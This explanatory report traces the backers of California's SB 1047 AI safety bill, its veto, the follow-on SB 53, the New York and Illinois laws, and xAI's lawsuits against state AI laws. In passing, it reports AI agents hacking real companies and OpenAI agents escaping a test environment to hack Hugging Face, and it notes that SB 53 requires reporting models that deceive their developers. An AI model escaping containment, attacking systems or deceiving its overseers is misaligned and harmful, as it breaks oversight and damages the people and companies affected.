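# Who backed California's SB 1047, and whether their alliance lasted

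## What was SB 1047, who backed it, and what came after the veto?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. At the time, no American state had binding safety rules for frontier models, the most capable and expensive of their day.

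The bill's unusual mix of supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, film and television artists, employees of the companies it would have regulated, and several of the most famous professors in AI. A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower Wiener bill, and New York and Illinois later passed their own frontier AI laws.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) would have had the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations, but not the $100 million threshold.

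SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

Under the bill, before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, and the company had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess the model's risks and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical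 harm remained. The bill also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and required developers to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

The Attorney General could enforce these duties by suing developers who failed to take "reasonable care". If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that had just crossed the threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, plus any damages.

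The whistleblower section was broader than the rest of the bill. It barred developers from silencing or punishing employees, contractors or unpaid advisers who took concerns to the state, and it covered dangerous models below the size threshold and conduct that broke no law. The bill also required cloud providers to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and it directed the state to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

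Some of this was weaker than what Wiener had proposed earlier in the summer. The June version, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, a stricter standard than reasonable care. Ari Kagan, cofounder of the AI toolmaker Momentum, told CalMatters (2024) that removing the Division weakened the bill, but he continued to support it.

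### Votes, opponents and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and a day later the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Some sources give other totals, probably because people recorded them before the tally was final. Ghaffary (2024) gave 41 to 9 for the Assembly. Wiener's office gave 49 to 15 for the Assembly in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 for the last Senate vote in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

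Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August. This fits Wiener's recollection on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) of about three months of near silence after the bill's introduction, until a few prominent accounts on Twitter "had a meltdown about it".

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). So did most of the state's business lobby. The California Chamber of Commerce asked in its *Floor Alert* (2024) for a national approach in place of state rules. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, joined seven other groups in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. They mainly objected that it regulated how models are made when it should have punished their misuse. They also called the harms "entirely theoretical" and the compliance costs real.

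Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter, worried that the bill would require them to build in a kill switch and make them responsible for copies that others had altered. The committee's staff correctly answered that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's own control. But the duty of reasonable care also covered altered copies, and a company that had given its model away could do little about what others did with it.

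Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, was the most prominent Democrat to oppose the bill. She called it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" in an interview with KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. She denied a report that her criticism was related to Wiener's possible run for her seat in Congress.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he acknowledged that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He objected first to the size threshold, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones and the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a model would be used, so a large system doing something trivial would face the same stringent standards as one making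 critical decisions. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

Wiener replied that Newsom's message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, doubted that anyone sincerely thought it covered too few models. That is an overstatement, since the Chamber of Commerce argued in 2025 that small firms could build dangerous models and said this had also been its position on SB 1047. The blog claims that wealthy investors close to Newsom, above all Ron Conway, talked him into the veto, but the only evidence it offers is their ties to him.

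### The backers and their organisers

Wiener got the idea for the bill from people in the industry. He told Frazier and colleagues that AI lab employees and startup founders had invited him to a series of dinners and salons because they feared that the public was relying on non-binding pledges. He published an outline in 2023, texted it to investors and technology executives, and heard almost nothing back.

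Three organisations then sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that formally promotes a bill and helps its author draft and defend it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI risk. Encode Justice was a youth organisation founded by teenagers. Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic group, had done little work on catastrophic risk. According to Astral Codex Ten, it contributed CalCompute, which was merged with the safety proposals in a deal.

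On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action published a tally of their supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Most of the round numbers below come from these groups.

| Backers | Date (2024) | Form of support | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | February to September | Drafting, lobbying, publicity | 3 organisations |
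| Registered organisations | 18 June | Entry in the Assembly committee's analysis | 39, sponsors included |
| Academic researchers, among them Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig | From August | Letters and statements | 70+ |
| Anthropic | August | Statement that the amended bill was good on balance | 1 company |
| Elon Musk | 26 August | Post on X | 1 |
| Current and former AI company employees | September | Open letter | 120+ |
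| Artists, mostly from Hollywood | September | Open letter | 180+ |
| Unions: SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, UFCW, Iron Workers, California Federation of Labor Unions | June to September | Registered support and letters | 5 |
| Youth leaders | By 29 September | Public support | 100+ |
| Members of the public | September | Calls to the governor; a petition | 4,000+ calls; 7,000+ signatures |

The sponsors also claimed the support of 77 percent of California voters. Astral Codex Ten reported a safer figure from a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, which found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against.

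The sponsors sought out much of the artists' support. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the campaign, reprinted the claim without disputing it. Some of the lab workers, by contrast, had sought out Wiener before there was a bill, though the 120 who signed in September may have been asked to.

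Musk's endorsement is the most likely to have been unprompted, though that is uncertain. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was also safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, and Astral Codex Ten guesses that he deserves much of the credit for the endorsement. Anthropic negotiated, withholding support from an earlier version and coming to support the bill after Wiener adopted its suggestions.

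By the end, publicity for the bill ran through the Center for AI Safety. The sponsors offered journalists interviews with Bengio, Lessig, Russell, three former OpenAI employees and five actors, all through a single email address there. Many people can back a bill this way without dealing with one another, and the arrangement may not last if the group in the middle leaves.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had campaigned against SB 1047. Wiener meanwhile put the two least disputed parts of the old bill, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, into a new one, SB 53. He added disclosure rules after the group recommended more transparency in its June 2025 report. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on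 29 September 2025. The California Governor's Office presented it as a model for the nation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, the published safety plan, incident reports, CalCompute and a form of whistleblower protection. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the outside audits, the checks on cloud customers and the proposed Board of Frontier Models. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 53 was a transparency law, whereas SB 1047 had been a liability law. A company with no safety policy can say so and still comply with SB 53, but Wiener is betting that this would be too embarrassing.

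The provisions that survived were also scaled back. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. SB 53 drops whistleblower protection for contractors and for employees whose work does not involve safety risks. It also adds requirements for large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally, and to report a model that deceives its own developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk.

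Newsom's main argument against SB 1047 was that it covered only the biggest models. SB 53 does too, and it reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Chamber of Commerce pointed this out at the time. It seems more likely that Newsom signed SB 53 because it dropped the earlier bill's liability provisions and mandates and drew on his own working group's template than because Wiener had addressed his objection about scope.

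### Which organisations came back

Groups that support or oppose a California bill can register their position with the committee that hears it, and the committee's staff print the names. The Assembly privacy committee's June 2024 list for SB 1047 has 39 supporters. Its September 2025 list for SB 53 has 56 entries but only 54 organisations, because Encode Justice, by then renamed Encode AI, appears under three names.

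| Status on the SB 53 list | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 10 | Apart Research, Depict.ai, Economic Security California Action, Elicit, Encode, Indivisible California StateStrong, Momentum, Nonlinear, Redwood Research, SEIU California |
| Did not return | 29 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; AE Studio, AI Safety Student Team (Harvard), Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, Causative Labs, Chapman University, Civic AI Security Program, Denizen, Enh Alpha, FAR AI, Fathom Radiant, The Future Society, General Agents, General Proximity, Gladstone AI, Higher Ground Labs, Kira Center, Latino Community Foundation, Lionheart Ventures, Loveable Labs, MIT AI Alignment, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, Mythos Ventures, New Media Studio, Normative, Panoplia Laboratories, Paper Farms, Safe AI Future, White Space Marketing Group |
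| New to the list of full supporters | 44 | Anthropic, California Federation of Labor Unions, Iron Workers, Secure AI Project, Future of Life Institute, AI Futures Project, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, The Midas Project, Existential Risk Observatory, ALTER, AI Lab Watch, Center for AI Policy, Secure AI Future, AI Policy Tracker, Transparency Coalition.ai, Center for AI and Digital Policy, AI for Animals, Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Children's Advocacy Institute, Parents Television and Media Council, Design It For Us, Young People's Alliance, Center for Youth and AI, NoSo November, Youth Power Project, Rights4Girls, All Girls Allowed, InnovateEDU, Oakland Privacy, Tech Oversight California, Public Interest Privacy Center, TechEquity Action, Center for Digital Democracy, The Signals Network, Frontlines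 Foundation, University of California, Brandes Lab at NYU, Scorecard, Eon Systems, Trevi Digital Assets Fund, Earningsstream |

If "Safe AI Future" and "Secure AI Future" are one organisation under two names, 11 supporters returned. The comparison also overstates how many of the 44 are new, because the June 2024 list predates most of the union support for SB 1047. Four of them (Anthropic, the Iron Workers, the state labour federation and ParentsTogether) had come out for that bill by the day of the veto, and Oakland Privacy had offered to support it if it was amended. SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW and the National Organization for Women backed SB 1047 late and are missing from the SB 53 list.

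Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored the milder bill that followed. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Most of the small startups and investors that had backed SB 1047 in 2024 were no longer among the supporters. Their absence is weak evidence that they changed their minds, because small companies tend to file letters when asked, and a milder bill with fewer opponents gave the organisers less reason to ask.

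Child-safety and youth groups filled much of the gap left by the startups. Their influence is clearest in a letter that Encode AI (2025) and 22 other organisations sent to Newsom on 24 September 2025. They wrote that lawmakers "failed to see what was coming" with social media, and asked him not to repeat the mistake. Eighteen of the 23 signers were also on the committee's SB 53 list, but only Encode had been on the June 2024 list. The campaign had therefore kept an organiser, but its supporters were largely different.

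### Preemption, New York and Illinois

In May 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws, including SB 53, for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump tried another route to preemption, which is federal action that overrides or blocks state law. In an executive order, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit can make legislators hesitate to pass one.

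New York went ahead with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the same month. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that lowered the fines and brought the text closer to California's law.

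Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Wiener had given up that idea to pass SB 53 less than a year earlier.

### Wiener's later course and the tests of an alliance

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the SB 1047 fight was "exceptionally painful", and he lost supporters over it. He still kept working on AI legislation, and in October 2025, weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he entered the race for Pelosi's San Francisco seat in Congress. She announced the next month that she would retire.

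Wiener was still a state senator on 3 September 2026, when he signed a joint statement with the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) cited recent reports of AI agents that had hacked real companies. It asked all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate an agreement on the pace of development that outside parties could verify. SB 1047 had no provision for companies to slow down together. All five signers were state legislators, so the statement shows an alliance among lawmakers but not what became of Wiener's 2024 supporters.

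For those people, a lasting alliance could take two forms. Former backers might act together again on a bill, a letter or a court case. Or they might separately support later AI safety measures that do not serve their own trade and for which they may lose money, an employer's goodwill or access to politicians. A union that defends its members' jobs, or a company that endorses rules its rivals would find harder to meet, may be doing useful work, but it would have had reason to do so even if SB 1047 had never existed.

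## Why did Elon Musk endorse the bill, and what has he done about AI law since?

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 in a post on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote, but California "should probably pass" the bill. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* quotes the rest of the post, in which he said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years, as he would for any technology that might endanger the public.

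Musk's post came in the last week of the legislative session, which Hetzner (2024) called a critical moment in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. The post probably changed few votes, since the Assembly passed the bill by three to one.

Musk disliked the bill's author. He had attacked Wiener on X over California's laws on transgender children, and in July 2024 he said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas because of another such law. He was therefore unlikely to have endorsed the bill as a favour to Wiener, and this history may be part of why he called the decision "tough".

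### Belief or rivalry

Musk's claim to have advocated AI regulation for 20 years is hard to check, but his well-known public warnings go back about ten. In 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI might need regulatory oversight, and in 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate it before it did serious harm. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but he launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

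The less flattering explanation is that Musk was feuding with OpenAI, which opposed the bill. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015, fallen out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued it twice by August 2024. A company that is behind its rivals can also gain from rules that slow everyone down.

But the bill would have applied to xAI too. As Hetzner pointed out, the company had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and SB 1047's penalties rose with the cost of the computing used to train a model. xAI's head of legal affairs also signed the employees' letter in favour of the bill. Belief seems a better explanation than rivalry, because Musk had been asking for this kind of law for years and it would have put real duties on his own company. Rivalry may still have made the decision easier. Musk also risked little by posting, since he could endorse the bill without promising that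 xAI would do anything if it failed.

### No known position on SB 53 or preemption

Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have taken a public position on SB 53 or on federal preemption of state AI laws. The committee's list of SB 53's supporters includes Anthropic but not xAI.

xAI seems to be complying with SB 53. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) links to an xAI disclosure dated 31 December 2025, and the file's name identifies it as a frontier AI framework, the kind of safety plan SB 53 requires. But a company can comply with a law it didn't want, and since December 2025 xAI has sued to block AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota.

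### The California suit

California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of the data they trained it on. Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Popular AI counts 12 topics the summary must cover, including the data's source and size, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned it. The law covers systems released since January 2022. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

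xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that the state is taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, because trade secrets can count as property. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the wording is unconstitutionally vague.

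In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) identified an early practical weakness in the property claim. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts those, xAI has to explain why a similar summary would ruin it in particular. xAI's strongest argument is that the law reaches back to models built before it existed, when developers could reasonably have expected to keep their data secret. Popular AI reports that xAI has also posted a summary in similarly broad terms, but told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

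In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI notes that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

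### Why SB 53 is at risk

The First Amendment claim matters most for AI safety law. American courts apply tests of varying strictness to laws that compel speech. Under the most lenient test, a state with a reasonable purpose can generally require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. Under the strictest, called strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it, and few laws survive. Bernal applied an intermediate test. xAI wants strict scrutiny, and California wants the most lenient test.

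SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information, such as their safety plans. If the Ninth Circuit held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a state makes an AI company describe its own product, any company could use that ruling against SB 53. The law lets companies redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj thinks would help defend it against a property claim, but redaction does little to answer a compelled-speech claim.

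SB 1047 would have been less vulnerable to xAI's legal theory. It also required a published safety protocol, but its central duties governed what a company did. Wiener made SB 53 easier to pass by shifting from liability to transparency, but that shift would also make the law easier to strike down if xAI's theory prevails.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that New York's and Illinois's laws could suffer too, though this would take longer because those states' courts are outside the Ninth Circuit and would not have to follow its ruling. The judges could also decide the appeal narrowly, without settling how much protection such speech deserves. Ben Rashkovich is a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed an amicus brief against xAI with almost 30 co-signers. He told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean towards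 California. Transformer warns, however, that even the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to sue and could delay legislation.

Musk's company and at least one supporter of SB 53 are on opposite sides of the case. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which registered support for SB 53 in 2025, announced in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it would file a brief for California.

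### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. It required their makers and users to take steps against discriminatory results. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law made developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the phrase from the complaint.

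On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join the case on the side of xAI, Musk's company. Like xAI, it invoked the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that Colorado's law required companies to prevent even unintended differences in how their products treated people of different races or sexes, while excusing discrimination meant to promote diversity. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit the states' power over AI.

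The law never took effect. Three days after the Justice Department's announcement, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court could rule on an injunction. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own Attorney General, Phil Weiser, had jointly asked to pause the case because legislators might soon replace the law. Legislators then replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Law reports that Governor Jared Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes since the day he signed the original, so xAI does not deserve all the credit.

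EPIC, a privacy group that opposes preemption, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged and may leave the court with little to decide. The law firm McDermott told clients in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* that it expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well. The state was still revising its rules in late October, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). There is no sign that the court has ruled on the constitutional claims.

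xAI's Minnesota suit challenges the state's ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban began. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed. xAI appealed the same day.

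### Do the lawsuits contradict his support for SB 1047?

Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 doesn't necessarily conflict with opposition to the three laws. SB 1047 was about mass casualties and attacks on critical infrastructure, and none of the three laws is. A person can want the state to stop an AI company from helping to build a biological weapon, yet object to the state asking for a list of datasets or telling developers how to handle race and sex. Musk's post endorsed one safety bill, with reservations, and many people who worry about catastrophic risk think that other kinds of AI law do more harm than good.

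This defence works well for Colorado but less well for Minnesota. Musk said he backed SB 1047 because governments should regulate any product that might endanger the public, and the Minnesota judge found that the public interest weighed heavily on the state's side.

It is weakest for California because of the argument xAI chose. The company could have relied on its trade-secret claim alone, which poses little threat to SB 53. It also asked for a reading of the First Amendment that would leave few disclosure laws safe, whatever their subject. Rashkovich told Transformer that one could "plausibly say" xAI wants no government disclosure requirements for AI at all. Lawyers tend to plead every argument they have, so the choice may reflect litigation practice more than Musk's beliefs. Still, a supporter of catastrophic-risk law would have had a reason to leave out the First Amendment argument,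 since it could also threaten SB 53.

The subjects also overlap somewhat. CAIDP argues that removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best way to keep AI from helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done this unless they know something about the data. That is a fair point about transparency in general, but AB 2013 requires only a broad summary of the data, which might well not show whether the material was removed.

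### The case against OpenAI

Musk came closest to the bill's other backers in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he filed in federal court in August 2024, three weeks before his post about SB 1047. He accused OpenAI of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had helped to found it, and he later asked the judge to stop it from becoming a for-profit company.

On 27 December 2024 Encode, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, asked to file an amicus brief in support of that request. It argued that a developer of such dangerous technology should stay controlled by a charity required to put the public first. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell publicly supported Encode's move. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion but offered Musk an early trial.

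The next month, twelve former OpenAI employees offered their own brief through their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig. They wrote that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit them and win their trust, and that ending that control would break a promise. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had publicly backed SB 1047. Hetzner reported that Kokotajlo had given up his OpenAI shares to avoid signing an agreement not to criticise the company.

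The 2024 coalition came closest to reuniting around Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but its members shared an opposition to the company's restructuring, not necessarily support for Musk. Hinton had called for the Royal Society to expel Musk only weeks before the former employees filed their brief.

OpenAI suspected that Encode had closer ties to Musk. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered OpenAI's subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. The company wanted to know about any links to Musk and demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53, which was then before the legislature. Calvin made this public in October, saying that Musk did not fund Encode and accusing OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company had good reason to ask who was behind a group that had joined the case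 on Musk's side. Asking about Musk was reasonable in a lawsuit he had brought, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53.

The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, with Russell as Musk's expert witness on AI. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge ruled for OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, the question that Encode and the former employees cared about. In June another judge dismissed xAI's separate claim that OpenAI had obtained its trade secrets through former xAI staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

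### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026, Musk and Altman both backed a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow AI development. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published that day, Amodei asked the industry to slow, but not halt, improvements in its models' capabilities. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) explained that he wanted developers to leave more time between major advances so that they could test each new model properly.

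Amodei feared that AI systems able to improve themselves would advance faster than their makers' ability to control them. He pointed to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He also wanted AI companies to work with governments to place permanent outside evaluators inside the companies (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

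Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026). He did not say that xAI would give evaluators access, delay a model or support a law requiring either.

xAI does not appear to have announced any such step since. Its legal strategy has not changed either: nine weeks after Musk's reply, its lawyers were in front of the Ninth Circuit, asking it to block California's disclosure law.

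## Did Hollywood's support for AI safety law outlast the bill?

SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, does not appear to have backed another bill on catastrophic risk since SB 1047. But in March 2026 it signed a declaration that went well beyond SB 1047, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Most of the union's other work on AI since the veto has concerned its members' voices, faces and pay.

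### The strike and the replica laws

SAG-AFTRA's members struck for 118 days in 2023, and AI was one of the hardest issues to settle. They feared digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness, because a studio with a convincing replica could make a new performance without hiring the actor. According to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*, the settlement required studios to get performers' informed consent before creating replicas and to pay them for the use.

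A union contract protects performers only from the companies that sign it, so SAG-AFTRA also sought laws. Newsom signed two at the union's Los Angeles headquarters on 17 September 2024. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602 bars contract clauses that let an employer use a digital replica in place of the performer's own work, unless the clause is reasonably specific about the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 bans replicas of dead people made without their estates' consent, and it removed exemptions for film and television.

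SB 1047 was still awaiting Newsom's decision. It dealt with catastrophic harm, so an actor who lost a part to a replica of herself would have had no claim under it.

### Two letters to Newsom

Earlier that month, SAG-AFTRA had written to Newsom in support of SB 1047. The union argued partly from experience, saying it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and citing fake pornography of its members and theft of their likenesses. It also described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The stolen likenesses gave performers good reason to distrust an industry that regulated itself, though they are weak evidence that AI might help someone build a weapon.

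Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, had a similar motive for her group's own letter. She told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Someone could support the bill for that reason without having a view on catastrophic risk.

The letter was still a departure for SAG-AFTRA. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that the union had never before backed an AI bill that did not directly concern its industry. The union was tracking 18 other state and federal AI bills that year, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

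The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) posted a joint letter, dated 19 September, that asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI later challenged in court.

Artists for Safe AI published its own open letter on 24 September, with more than 125 signatories. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom...* (2024) also lists Shonda Rhimes, Pedro Pascal and Ava DuVernay. By the veto five days later, the bill's sponsors counted more than 180 signatories.

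The signers thanked Newsom for the replica laws, then told him that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone". They relied on other people's expertise, citing warnings from engineers and academics and a letter from AI company employees about biological weapons and cyberattacks. They could add political weight of their own. They reminded Newsom that they had voted for him, and some had also donated to him, including Abrams, who gave $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

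The signers also included SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher; its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland; its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher; and 12 members of its national board, including Sean Astin of *The Lord of the Rings*. Encode Justice had recruited many performers to the campaign, but a person in touch with the signers told The Verge that one of the signers had written the letter.

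Their worries differed. The comedian Adam Conover, who made a video for the bill, dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing" but thought the industry's billionaires were causing real risks. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) describes a video in which Mark Ruffalo grouped together terrorist attacks, lost jobs and deepfakes, although SB 1047 would have done little about the last two. Astin's reasons were closer to the bill's purpose. In a personal letter to Newsom, he argued that California still needed SB 1047 because no other bill sought to regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters behind them.

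The Verge's source also said some signers felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected he had signed the replica bills with such fanfare to make people think he had dealt with everything artists wanted on AI, and that he would then veto the "big one". Others still trusted him to sign it.

This is one anonymous person's account of other people's suspicions, and there is a simpler explanation. The union had pushed hard for the replica bills, and signing them did much less harm to Newsom's standing with the technology industry than signing SB 1047 would have. He had also publicly voiced doubts about SB 1047 that same week, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were trying to mislead its supporters.

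### SB 53 and preemption

SAG-AFTRA does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53. It is not on the Assembly committee's list of supporters, or among the supporters verified by 9 September in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). It also did not sign the joint letter of 7 August 2025 in which Encode (2025) and 33 other signers asked an Assembly committee to pass the bill. Other unions, including the state labour federation and the Iron Workers, are listed as supporters.

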